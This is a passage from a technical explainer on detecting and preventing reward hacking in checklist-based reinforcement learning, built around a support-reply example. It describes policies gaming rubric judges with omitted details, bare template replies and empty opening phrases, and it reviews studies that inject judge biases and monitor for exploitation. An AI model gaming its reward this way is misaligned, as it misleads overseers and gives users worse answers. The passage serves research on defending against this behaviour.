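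MAUVE's agreement with human readers also depends on the embedding. Krishna and colleagues chose MAUVE because earlier work had found that it agreed closely with human judgements. Liu and colleagues used that work's judgements of eight GPT-2 settings and recalculated the scores on texts of 256 tokens. For how human the text seemed, MAUVE's rank correlation with the judgements was −0.21 with GPT-2 embeddings and 0.90 with embeddings from a model called ELECTRA, while CHORD's was 0.98. Correlations based on eight settings are imprecise, and Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result to MAUVE's sensitivity to length. Even so, a developer who relies on the default embedding should first check it on text of the relevant kind and length.

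### Using CHORD and simple counts for short replies

CHORD is a doubtful choice for the support firm without further work, because a very short reply can be coherent. The policy's three-sentence reply to Dana contradicts nothing and follows a sensible order. At 21 words, it is also shorter than any of Liu and colleagues' test passages, which had at least four sentences and 100 words. CHORD's vectors capture more than coherence, so the metric may still respond to bare replies, but nobody has tested this.

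Changing the request to the model may help. When Liu and colleagues replaced 5% of the safe answers in a collection with unsafe ones, CHORD detected the change, and it did so more clearly when the request mentioned safety instead of coherence. In another test, they gave the model the source text along with each answer. A wrong number, name or negation then moved the distance by 112 to 381 standard deviations, compared with −0.4 for a correct paraphrase. With GPT-2-large embeddings, the distance moved by less than 6. Giving the model each prompt along with its reply could similarly reveal replies that don't fit their prompts, which MAUVE on replies alone cannot do. Liu and colleagues caution that other properties, including style, need their own requests and controls.

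The firm can build such a control from the deletion audit by trimming each of several hundred staff replies to the shortest version that still scores 5/5, and paraphrasing the same replies at full length. It then scores both sets against other staff replies. A suitable metric should change much more for the trimmed set than for the paraphrases. This test works equally well for MAUVE, and it shows before any training starts how low the score would fall in a real collapse.

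CHORD is also slower and uses more memory than MAUVE. Its default model took 46.5 seconds and 54 gigabytes of graphics memory to process 500 documents, while MAUVE's took about 2 seconds and 5 gigabytes. A smaller version of CHORD, trained to imitate the large one, took 5.3 seconds and 7 gigabytes and still detected all nine kinds of damage at their most severe.

Simple statistics take almost no compute. One of them, *unigram entropy*, measures how evenly a collection of texts uses different words, and it falls when the vocabulary narrows. Liu and colleagues compared it with MAUVE and CHORD on continuations of web articles, using 80 texts from each source. They used GPT-2-medium as three of the sources, once with ordinary sampling, once with a high temperature that makes unlikely words more common, and once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word.

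| Source of the continuation | CHORD (lower is closer) | MAUVE (higher is closer) | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.1 | 0.92 | 7.07 |
| GPT-2-medium, ordinary sampling | 58.3 | 0.80 | 6.81 |
| GPT-2-medium, high temperature | 145.3 | 0.94 | 7.28 |
| GPT-2-medium, greedy | 216.9 | 0.11 | 6.12 |
| SEDD | 244.1 | 0.88 | 7.09 |
| MDLM | 291.1 | 0.87 | 7.20 |

Greedy decoding, the closest of these cases to a policy that has settled on a template, stands out on all three measures. Krishna and colleagues found the same pattern by counting repeated tokens. On average, 15.4% of the tokens in human text had already appeared among the previous 20 tokens, compared with 59.5% under greedy decoding. For a failure this obvious, counting repeated tokens is about as informative as using an embedding. Entropy is much less useful for detecting incoherent text. SEDD's entropy is almost identical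 to that of human text, although its text is among the furthest from human writing by CHORD's measure.

Developers should compare each statistic with its value for staff replies rather than just try to raise or lower it. High-temperature text has more entropy than human text, and greedy text scores best on *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the tokens, so lower is usually considered better. Greedy text had a perplexity of 2.9, compared with 27.7 for the human continuations.

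For the support firm, the most direct statistics are the median number of sentences, the share of replies with three sentences or fewer, and the share that contain the policy's most common sentence. If "Thank you for contacting us" appears in 2% of staff replies and 90% of the policy's, the developer can identify that sentence as a template, whereas MAUVE might show only a lower score. The firm can record these statistics at every checkpoint, run MAUVE at fewer of them, and read a sample of replies whenever the statistics or the MAUVE score changes, since replies can differ from the staff's writing without being worse for customers.

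## Telling a degenerate short output from a concise one

A low MAUVE score shows that a policy's replies have moved away from the staff's. Customers may still be no worse off, because staff may write more than anyone wants to read. A developer therefore has to find out both whether the text has left the target style and whether it has become worse for its reader. In one study of news summaries, the two answers seem to have differed.

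### Summaries that became shorter and better

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained models to summarise BBC articles in one sentence. The reward resembled a checklist with one item, the absence of unsupported claims. A classifier estimated the probability that the article supported (*entailed*) the whole summary, and the last token received the logarithm of that probability. The algorithm was a policy-gradient method with a value model and a KL penalty, much like PPO but without clipping. The value model trained for 5,000 steps before the policy changed, so initial value estimates that were too low are unlikely to have caused any shortening.

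The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, gave these results. The two reinforcement-learning runs also used different sampling temperatures.

| | Before RL | RL, stronger penalty | RL, weaker penalty | BBC's own sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 21.69 | 20.14 | 17.72 | – |
| Classifier finds it entailed | 63.93% | 83.17% | 94.66% | – |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.32 | 44.80 | 41.77 | – |
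| Raters: supported by the article | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% | 23.6% |
| Raters: captures the main idea (salience) | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% | 62.6% |
| Raters: concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% | 30.3% |

ROUGE measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, in this case the article's original opening sentence. Human raters thought the summaries improved under the weaker penalty, although they were four words shorter and their lower ROUGE scores alone would suggest a decline. Three people rated each of 100 summaries. The published error margins are too narrow because they treat the three ratings of each summary as independent, but the gains in salience and conciseness are still about 2.6 and 3.8 standard errors if we count only the 100 summaries.

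ROUGE could not show the improvement because it scores a summary by its overlap with the BBC's sentence. That sentence often contains facts found nowhere else in the article, and the raters scored it below every model's summaries for both support and conciseness. The policy had moved away from a target that poorly reflected what readers needed. MAUVE would have the same limitation with the same references.

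Training changed the summaries much less when the starting ones were sound. On Reddit posts, the classifier accepted 94% of summaries before reinforcement learning. Training shortened them by only 4%, and ROUGE scores barely changed.

Roit and colleagues also examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training, usually from rejected to accepted. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail such as a time, a place or the reason for an arrest. As in the support example, the policy has an incentive to leave details out because an omitted detail can't be wrong. This helps readers when the detail was false, but it deprives them of information when the detail was true and useful.

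The raters' questions could not fully separate those outcomes. Raters judged whether a summary was comprehensible, supported, concise and about the main idea, but not whether it left out anything useful or read like BBC writing. In one example, the policy dropped the detail that two people arrested after a boy's death were suspected of manslaughter. A summary like that could pass all four questions. Human raters who work through a fixed list can miss the same things a checklist does, so a test for bare replies also needs an open question, such as which of two replies the reader would rather receive.

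### When shortening goes too far

Roit and colleagues warned that rewarding entailment alone could produce degenerate summaries that copy the article or contain very little information, and they used the KL penalty to prevent this. Summaries got shorter as the penalty weakened, which they attributed to the policy including fewer details to avoid inconsistencies.

Roit and colleagues reserved the word "degenerate" for a run with their smallest model, rather than applying it to that shortening. The model, which had 220 million parameters, ended up writing summaries half as long as the references. This happened at the stronger penalty setting, which hardly changed the length of the larger models' summaries. They suggest that larger policies generalise better, and that a larger reference model is better at assigning low probability to uninformative summaries. If so, a penalty strength that is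 safe for one model may not be safe for a smaller one.

No human ratings seem to exist for the collapsed summaries. The small model in the main results averaged 17.72 words, so the raters probably saw summaries from a more stable version. The label "degenerate" is plausible for a sentence cut in half, but it is based on length and reward, not on readers' opinions.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, report a case that is harder to classify. They used GRPO without a KL penalty, and the main part of the reward for long answers required every claim to be supported. On questions about a supplied document, one model's answers fell from 14.2 claims to 6.2, while the share of correct claims rose from 85.2% to 95.4%. Training removed about two wrong claims per answer, but it also cut the correct ones from about 12.1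 to 5.9, whereas nearly all the correct claims survived in Chen and colleagues' biographies.

Wang and colleagues describe overly brief answers as reward hacking. However, when they added a reward for answers that a language model judge rated above the original model's, the number of claims did not meaningfully increase. They suspect the judge rated the shorter answers higher because the long ones contained so many errors. Counting correct claims before and after training shows how many were lost, but someone still has to decide whether the reader needed them.

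### Style and usefulness in emails

The closest evidence to the support firm's problem is *Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned language models to write emails in a particular person's style. The training was supervised, so there was no reward to hack. *Panza* used MAUVE to measure style and BLEU, a word-overlap score, to compare each generated email with the one the person had sent.

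To check these metrics, they chose eight models with different combinations of scores and asked the person whose emails they had used to rate the results. A 3 meant he would send the email with at most minor changes, and a 1 meant it needed a complete rewrite.

| BLEU and MAUVE | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| Both high (two models) | 2.6 |
| High BLEU, lower MAUVE (one model) | 2.125 |
| Lower BLEU, with or without high MAUVE (the rest) | 1.83 or less |

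Usefulness was highest when both scores were high, and a good style match did not make up for the wrong content. The study was small, with one rater and eight hand-picked models. The rater judged the emails as their sender, and a recipient might have disagreed.

In a larger test in the same paper, six people rated models trained on their own emails. The fine-tuned models averaged 2.56 and 2.65, and an untuned model that could look up the person's past emails averaged 2.10. But on a fixed set of prompts, two of the six rated the untuned model highest, one narrowly (2.25 against 2.13 and 2.00) and the other clearly (2.94 against 2.50 and 2.19). Untuned models scored below 0.02 on MAUVE for all five people in the paper's detailed results, so at least one user probably found emails in the wrong style more useful.

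The target style can also be the shorter one. Asked to tell two people when the sender was free, the untuned model wrote five sentences, starting with a stock greeting, while the model tuned on one donor's emails wrote two. The drop in length alone might have suggested a collapse, but the model had learned to write like its user.

### Five comparisons

To answer both questions, the support firm can make five comparisons on held-out customer messages. Each should include the reference model, to show whether the policy lost the target style during PPO training or never had it.

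The firm regrades the replies against the checklist with a judge that wasn't used in training. If the score drops sharply, the training judge was probably too generous. If it stays high, the policy does meet the criteria, but the replies may still have lost quality in ways the checklist doesn't measure.

**MAUVE on full replies.** A MAUVE score well below the staff baseline is good evidence that the style has changed, but a high score needs more careful interpretation. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) lists truncation among the faults that MAUVE can miss with GPT-2 embeddings. *SOL* (2026) confirms that MAUVE also failed to detect the replacement of random tokens near the start of a text. A policy that drops the greeting and apology might therefore keep a good score. The firm should trust a high score only if the metric has passed the test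 with trimmed staff replies.

**MAUVE on length-matched replies.** This second score shows whether the sentences themselves still resemble the staff's.

A language model judge sees the customer's message, the account record and two replies, one from the policy and one from the reference model, and picks the better reply without seeing the checklist. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, removing the checklist reversed the judges' preference. The judge should come from a different model family than the policy and the training judge, whose mistakes the policy may have learned to exploit.

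*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four model families judge one another's answers. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges, with an average of 6.7. A policy that wins 55% of comparisons under a related judge might therefore win only 48% under an unrelated one. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judges wrongly passed their own outputs more often than other models' even when a program could check the criterion. A vote among five families reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

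The order of the two replies matters even more. Swapping them changed the judge's choice in 55.4% of Awuni and colleagues' pairs. The firm should run every pair in both orders and count a reversal as a tie. If most pairs end in ties, the judge is of little use.

**Blind human reading.** Different people should answer the two questions. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked readers to compare imitations of famous authors without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Readers with a degree in creative writing strongly preferred the human versions over those from prompted models, for both style and quality. General readers had no significant preference on style and favoured the AI text on quality. Billing emails are very different from fiction, but the firm would be wise to ask its staff whether a reply sounds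 like a colleague and ask customers which reply they would rather receive.

Staff should also see some genuine replies. When Nicolicioiu and colleagues asked acquaintances to spot computer-written emails, the acquaintances wrongly suspected 24% of the real ones. A preference rate based on 200 independent pairs has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a clear loss but not a subtle one.

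### Reading the results together

Suppose the firm has two trained policies. Policy A writes the three bare sentences that Dana received. Policy B comes from another run and answers her like this:

> Hi Dana, I'm sorry about the double charge. We billed you for your old plan on the day you changed to the new one. I've refunded the £18, and it should reach you within five working days. If it doesn't, you can reply here and I'll look into it. I hope you enjoy the new plan!

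All the scores below are invented. The two preference rates compare each policy's replies with the reference model's, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Invented result | Staff | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median sentences | 10 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Checklist score, new judge | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| MAUVE, full replies | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| MAUVE, length-matched | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
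| Checklist-free judge prefers it | – | – | 22% | 63% |
| Customers prefer it | – | – | 18% | 66% |
| Staff doubt that a colleague wrote it | 20% | 30% | 85% | 45% |

The two policies have almost equal checklist scores, and both have low full-text MAUVE because their replies no longer match the staff's style. Policy B's replies differ from the staff's mainly in length, since its MAUVE score nearly matches the reference model's when the lengths are equal. Policy A's sentences have changed as well. Policy A's replies are degenerate and leave customers worse off. Policy B's are concise and leave customers better off, but the policy still fails if the firm wanted replies that sound like its staff. The firm would have to choose between that style and the shorter replies that customers prefer.

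The table below covers the main patterns. "Low" means well below the reference model's score. "Readers" means customers, though the checklist-free judge can serve as a cheaper substitute.

| Full-text MAUVE | Length-matched MAUVE | Readers prefer | Left the target style? | Worse for the reader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | Policy, or no preference | No sign of it | No |
| Similar | Similar | Reference model | No sign of it | Yes; check facts and whether replies fit their messages |
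| Low | Similar | Policy, or no preference | Yes, mainly in length | No; the replies are concise |
| Low | Similar | Reference model | Yes, mainly in length | Yes; useful content is missing |
| Low | Low | Policy, or no preference | Yes, in wording too | No; the target may be a poor model |
| Low | Low | Reference model | Yes, in wording too | Yes; the replies are degenerate |

Roit and colleagues' summaries probably belong in one of the two rows where the style has changed but readers are no worse off, though nobody can tell which without MAUVE scores. A low MAUVE score can also mean that the policy's outputs have become longer than the target or that their formatting has changed, so the developer should check the median length before calling them concise.

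If the judge and the customers disagree, the customers' answer should normally decide the last column, provided they had enough information to assess the reply. Dana might be content with a short, polite reply that omits a refund she doesn't know about, at least until her bank statement arrives. The firm should therefore show its readers the account record or count how many customers have to write in again.

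## Repairing the checklist and the judge

The deletion audit found five sentences in the staff's reply to Dana that earn no credit. Two of them, about the refund and the bank's delay, contain information she needs. The most direct repair is to add a presence criterion for each, and a third for the cause of the problem, which the bare reply also omits. This brings the checklist to eight criteria. The bare reply scores 5/8. The staff's longer reply scores 8/8, as does Policy B's concise reply, which covers the cause, the refund and the date in five sentences.

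Most published repairs were designed to fix policies that write too much. Some also help against bare replies, but a few would encourage them.

### Balancing coverage and precision

*Eat Your Precision* starts from the observation that an ordinary checklist score measures *recall*, the share of the desired content that a response covers. Its FORK reward adds *precision*, the share of the response that is worth having. A language model splits the response into units of about one sentence and discards greetings and transitions. It then matches criteria to units. Each criterion carries one point of credit, divided equally among the units that address it, so four sentences on the same point get a quarter each. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold, which the model sets for each response. Precision is the fraction of units that are both necessary and factually correct.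 The reward is a weighted harmonic mean,

$$R_{\text{FORK}}=\frac{(1+b^2)\cdot\text{Prec}\cdot\text{Rec}}{b^2\cdot\text{Prec}+\text{Rec}},$$

where a larger *b* gives recall more weight. (The paper calls this constant β, which is also the usual symbol for the strength of the KL penalty.)

The main experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts. GPT-5.4 then compared each policy's answers with the original model's, without seeing the checklist.

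| Reward | Recall | Precision | Characters | Win rate, RubricHub-Medical | Win rate, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – | – |
| Ordinary checklist score | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| FORK, *b* = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

The paper's headline gains, from 10.6% to 68.0% and from 22.1% to 74.1%, are measured against OnlineRubrics, which adds criteria during training by comparing the policy's answers with the original model's. The gains over the ordinary checklist score are larger. The win rate depends on the judge's instructions, and FORK's medical win rate was 84.8% under a different prompt.

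All of this evidence concerns long outputs. Even the FORK policy wrote more than the original model, so the runs do not show how the reward would affect a policy that already writes too little.

A reward for precision alone would make that problem worse. "Your May bill shows two charges" is one necessary and correct sentence, so its precision is 1, and adding a second sentence could only lower the score or leave it unchanged. FORK avoids this by including recall, but recall is only as good as the checklist. The next table applies FORK to the three replies to Dana, counting every sentence as a unit. Three sentences in each reply are necessary under the original checklist. Under the repaired one, all five sentences in Policy B's reply are necessary, as are five of the eight in the staff reply.

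| Reward | Bare reply | Policy B's reply | Staff's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original checklist | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Original checklist with FORK, *b* = 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Repaired checklist | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Repaired checklist with FORK, *b* = 1 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Repaired checklist with FORK, *b* = 2 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

On the original checklist, FORK turns a tie into a strong preference for the bare reply. If 5% of the reference model's replies are short, as before, and the KL strength is 0.1, 83% of replies under the best policy would be short. On the repaired checklist with *b* = 1, the bare reply ties with the staff's, because three missing criteria out of eight lower the score exactly as much as three surplus sentences out of eight. Raising *b* to 2 makes the staff's reply score higher. But in the medical runs, *b* = 2 gave lower precision and slightly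 lower recall than *b* = 1.25, so a high *b* may have drawbacks.

The firm should therefore add the missing criteria first and consider a precision term only if replies then become padded. Increasing the weight on absence criteria is an even worse fix for short replies, since longer replies break those criteria more often. It didn't help with long answers either in *Eat Your Precision*, where the reweighted policy still wrote 9,106 characters on average and won only 8.5% of comparisons.

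### Making criteria demand substance

A checklist can cover the right topics and still give credit for merely mentioning them. In a weighted sum, a policy can also make up for one missing essential by collecting several easy points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* addresses both problems with a method called ProRubric, which sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups before training. A group earns its weight only if the response meets every criterion in it:

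$$R_{\text{group}}=\frac{\sum_g W_g\prod_{i\in g}q_i}{\sum_g W_g}.$$

Here $W_g$ is the total weight of group *g*, and $q_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion *i* and 0 otherwise. If the other two criteria in a group of three each have an independent 50% chance of passing, meeting the third adds only a quarter of the group's weight on average. Each group also has a *failure clause*, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the response contains.

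The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts. After training with the ordinary sum, the model scored 26.0 on physicians' criteria that training had not used, down from 54.1 before training. ProRubric raised this to 36.8, and the share of ordinary criteria met rose from 32.1% to 35.0%. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them gave a score of 34.9, and ProRubric without its failure clauses gave 34.5, so most of the gain came from changing how the points add up. Halving the response limit under the ordinary sum made answers 42% shorter, but the score was still only 27.1.

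ProRubric's answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's, so this is again evidence about long outputs. Edits made to answers before training give some indication of how the method would handle short ones. Deleting an answer's key recommendation lowered the ProRubric reward by 2.2 points out of 100, compared with 0.9 under the ordinary sum. Paraphrasing an answer changed either reward by about one point, so the repaired reward was only slightly better at detecting the loss of important advice.

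Grouping the support firm's original five criteria would increase the advantage of short replies. The bare reply meets all five, so it passes under any grouping, while longer drafts have more chances to fail a whole group. With all five in one group and the earlier 3% risk of each fault per sentence, a reply of *n* sentences (three or more) has an expected score of $0.97^{2n}$. Three sentences would score 0.83 and ten would score 0.54, so grouping widens the gap between them from 0.07 to 0.29.

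A failure clause can be more useful if it names an omission. The firm could cancel credit for the next step whenever the reply doesn't tell the customer whether she will get her money back. Dana's bare reply would lose that point, and Policy B's would keep it.

None of this works if the judge gives credit for content that isn't there. In Fan and Yoon's deletion test, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases after the required content was deleted. Their remedy, MetaRubric, has the judge give each criterion three scores from 0 to 1. *Satisfaction* measures whether the response fulfils the requirement, *coverage* whether it contains the required information or action, and *support* whether the available evidence backs it up. The lowest of the three is the criterion's final score. An invented refund would score high on coverage but low on support, and "we are looking into it" should score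 low on coverage.

MetaRubric has two further checks that are useful against bare replies. The first pairs each training prompt with a copy in which one important fact is different, and adapts the criteria to match. A firm could pair Dana's message with a copy in which the £18 charge is correct. A stock reply that fits both messages would then fail any criterion that depends on the difference.

In the second check, a small language model answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the response. Fan and Yoon remove questions that the model can answer from the question's wording alone. For Dana, one question might be how much money she will get back. The staff's reply and Policy B's both contain the answer, but the bare reply does not. Unlike a general judge, the small model has no account record, so it can't look up the missing refund amount.

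Fan and Yoon trained several models with GRPO and compared MetaRubric with ordinary GRPO under a fixed judge. MetaRubric scored higher in all 21 comparisons, with gains of 6 to 20 percentage points in accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. When they removed the coverage and support scores and a limit on unsupported claims elsewhere in the response, performance fell by 1.2 points on one medical benchmark and 2.6 on another. They trained each configuration only once, and these scores do not show whether responses became too short. Still, MetaRubric is one of the more promising repairs for bare replies because it directly targets missing content.

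### Finding gaps before and during training

The deletion audit finds gaps in the checklist by trimming good replies, but a developer can also look for gaps by asking a model to write bad replies that pass. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this second method in a loop that runs before training. One model writes a reply that should meet every criterion but fail at the task. The usual judge checks that the reply gets full marks, and another judge checks that its defect is real and serious. A repair model then revises the checklist until the bad reply loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The loop stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

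Across nine sets of response pairs, the repaired checklists gave the better response the higher score in 77.1% of cases on average, compared with 70.1% for checklists written in one step. When a model described possible defects without writing actual responses, the resulting checklists reached only 71.7%, probably because some of the imagined defects weren't real and the repairs penalised good answers.

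Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three models with GRPO on 2,000 prompts. Their checklists gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every comparison that controlled for length or style. This is some evidence that the policies improved for reasons other than length, but no run started from a policy whose outputs were too short. The support firm could adapt the loop by prompting the attacking model for the shortest reply that still passes, which should produce text like Dana's bare reply.

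The method in *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) continues the search during training. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a good response, called an anchor, to each prompt. At every step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring response with the anchor. If the policy's response exploits a loophole, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that sets the whole reward to zero when violated. Otherwise, the judge turns the most important difference in quality between the two responses into a sharper criterion. For a question about music and plant growth, the checklist had asked for detailed examples and specific studies, but a general discussion could pass. The revised criterion required at least two named studies or experiments.

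Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and measured how often a judge preferred the policy's responses to the anchors. With a fixed checklist, this win rate peaked around step 100 and then fell. With CARE, it kept rising, to 47% at the end of training. The anchors made a large difference to the repairs. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about loopholes when it had an anchor, but only 67.1% without one.

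The support firm already has anchors, because its staff have answered thousands of messages. A judge comparing the bare reply with the staff's would have a good chance of noticing the refund. However, the firm should be careful with criteria that can cancel the whole reward. Making "no unsupported claim" one of them would raise the advantage of three-sentence replies over ten-sentence ones from 0.07 to about 0.20. Such criteria are safer for essential content than for faults that become more likely with length. Li and colleagues' published examples include a missing-detail fault, but their experiments do not isolate policies whose outputs became short.

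It takes less work to keep the criteria's wording and vary which ones count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues remove a random part of the checklist at each training step, always keeping at least three criteria and using the same ones for every response to a prompt. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then earns no reward when that criterion is absent. For an 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropout rates of 30–50% worked best, while 60% did slightly worse than no dropout.

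Dropout does not change what the checklist rewards on average. If the firm keeps three of its five criteria at random, a reply that fails one of the five scores 1 in 40% of cases and 2/3 in the other 60%. Its average is 0.8, the same as its score on all five criteria. Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for GRPO. Before GRPO standardises the scores, dropout multiplies each expected advantage by the same constant, and any further effect comes from the added noise, which is greatest when a response's advantage depends on a single criterion.

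Dana's bare reply passes all five criteria, so it passes every subset, and dropout gives the policy no extra reward for mentioning the refund. Dropout might slow the spread of a template, since the policies trained with it kept more varied wording. But the policies in these experiments wrote long, template-like answers, and in science the late responses from the run without dropout all reached the length limit. PPO adds another uncertainty because the value model would have to learn from random scores. In the example, their standard deviation is about 0.16, more than twice the 0.07 advantage of three sentences over ten.

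### Hardening the judge

Even with a complete checklist, the judge must be able to detect missing content. Zhao and colleagues, whose policy had collapsed to empty opening phrases, retrained judges on examples of this fault. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. They labelled these sentences incorrect because the first sentence usually restates the task without solving it. They then fine-tuned models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on these examples and the original 160,000.

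In the earlier test with ten empty responses, the new 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% on average and the larger one 0.8%, compared with 67% for the judge from the collapsed run. Most of this improvement came without the new examples, since the same small model accepted 12.6% before any fine-tuning and 1.1% after fine-tuning on the original 160,000 examples alone. Adding the truncated responses mainly helped in the worst cases, reducing the highest acceptance rate for any phrase from 11.5% to 2.9%. Agreement with human graders on ordinary responses hardly changed.

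This repair's test comes closest to the problem of short outputs. However, the figures come from grading fixed phrases, which is easier than grading a policy that can search for new ones. Zhao and colleagues found that phrases similar in meaning to the known ones could also fool judges. Using more computation during grading was not a reliable defence either. When they asked the 7-billion-parameter model to reason step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, it accepted 40.4% of the empty responses, compared with 12.6% without these steps.

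The support firm can make similar training examples by deleting the sentence that meets one criterion and marking that criterion as failed. It shouldn't mark the whole shortened reply as bad, because the other sentences may still meet their own criteria. The examples should also include concise replies that pass every criterion, such as Policy B's. Without them, the judge could learn to fail replies for being short, and the policy would then learn to pad its replies.

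Knowing which of a judge's remaining errors a policy will exploit first would help. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a test environment for studying this. CHERRL gives a judge a known bias by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever a response has a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain layout. It records the ordinary score separately, so researchers can see when the policy starts to exploit the bonus. Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, exploited the bonus in six of eight settings.

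How soon the policy exploited a feature depended on whether the feature tended to appear in good responses from the start. Wang, Hao and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an *odds ratio*, which is the odds of the feature among successful responses divided by its odds among unsuccessful ones. In the instruction-following runs, exploitation came at step 116 with a ratio of 1.09, at step 301 with 0.86 and at step 478 with 0.53. Higher ratios also went with earlier exploitation in the three medical runs. Once the policy had found a feature, how fast it spread seemed to depend on how easily the model could produce it. The slowest to spread was a strict layout, which the untrained model produced only 66% of the time when asked.

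None of the injected features was brevity, but a developer can calculate the same ratio for it. In the support example, three-sentence replies get full marks 83% of the time and ten-sentence replies 54% of the time, so the odds ratio is about 4.2. That is far above any value in CHERRL, and any language model can easily stop early. Both facts suggest that the policy would find short replies quickly. The comparison is rough because CHERRL measures success by a judge without the added bias, whereas the firm's full marks come from the faulty checklist.

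Researchers can use the same environment to test monitoring tools. An agent that saw only prompts, responses, total scores and checklists located the start of exploitation to within 16 steps in five of six runs, and was off by 82 steps in the other. A chart of median length would be a simpler way to get a first warning of length collapse.

### Adding a limit on length

A length term looks like the obvious answer to short replies, but a badly chosen one can cause new trouble, as it did in Le and colleagues' runs. A safer term would penalise replies that are too short or too long and leave a wide range between them alone. With *n* for the number of sentences and limits $\ell$ and $u$, one such term is

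$$L(n)=\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{n}{\ell},\;\frac{u}{n}\right).$$

If most staff replies have between 6 and 16 sentences, the firm can set $\ell=6$ and $u=16$ and multiply the checklist score by *L*. A reply with either 3 or 32 sentences then keeps half its score.

The next table shows the expected reward with the same 3% risks. The "peak" column uses a different term, $\exp[-(\ln(n/10))^2/0.5]$, which is highest at exactly ten sentences. The last column applies the wide range to the earlier checklist with ten presence criteria.

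| Sentences | Original checklist | Original × range | Original × peak | Ten presence criteria × range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.74 |

With the original checklist, the wide range stops replies from collapsing to three sentences but moves the best length to six, the bottom of the range. The checklist score still drops slightly with each extra sentence, which rewards the policy for writing as little as the range allows. The peaked term keeps the best length at ten but pushes every reply towards it, removing the natural variation in the length of staff replies. The last column avoids both problems because the criteria themselves now reward writing up to ten sentences, so the length term only has to discourage extremes.

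A single range for all messages would also penalize replies that should be short. In the earlier case, where 5% of replies are short and the KL strength is 0.1, the best policy that can change only length would write short replies less than 0.1% of the time under the wide range. The firm can avoid this by basing the limits for each training message on the length of the staff's own reply, say 0.6 and 1.6 times that length. A three-sentence reply then keeps its full score if the staff member also answered in three sentences.

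Multiplying the score by *L* is safer than adding *L* to it, because a sum lets a policy make up for missing content with the right length. Ten harmless sentences with no useful content score 0.4 on the original checklist, because they break neither absence criterion. If the firm added a length bonus, this output would receive the full bonus, whereas multiplication would leave its score at 0.4.

Two experiments also support the choice of a product, but only indirectly, because neither involved a length term. *Eat Your Precision* compared the harmonic mean of precision and recall with their simple average. Recall was 32.5% with the harmonic mean but only 26.2% with the average, as the policy traded coverage for precision. In a version of CARE that only repaired loopholes, Li and colleagues averaged the anti-loophole criteria with the others instead of letting them cancel the reward, and results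 were worse on all their benchmarks.

Even a well-designed length term cannot ensure that a reply contains the necessary content. The policy could add seven polite sentences to Dana's bare reply and reach the staff's usual length without mentioning the refund. Similarly, a template with a greeting, four paragraphs and a signature could satisfy rules about structure without adding the missing content. But the padded reply would still score at most 5/8 on the repaired checklist.

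### Does each new criterion become a new target?

Every repair changes what the policy can exploit. A criterion that requires a refund amount may lead the policy to invent one, and a criterion about timing may lead it to put "within five working days" in every reply, whether or not it is true. Li and colleagues' runs provide evidence for this concern. Adding two general criteria against reward hacking to a fixed checklist kept performance stable for longer, but it began to decline after about step 220. Without its loophole repairs, CARE only kept adding or sharpening quality criteria, and its performance also peaked at around step 200 and then got worse.

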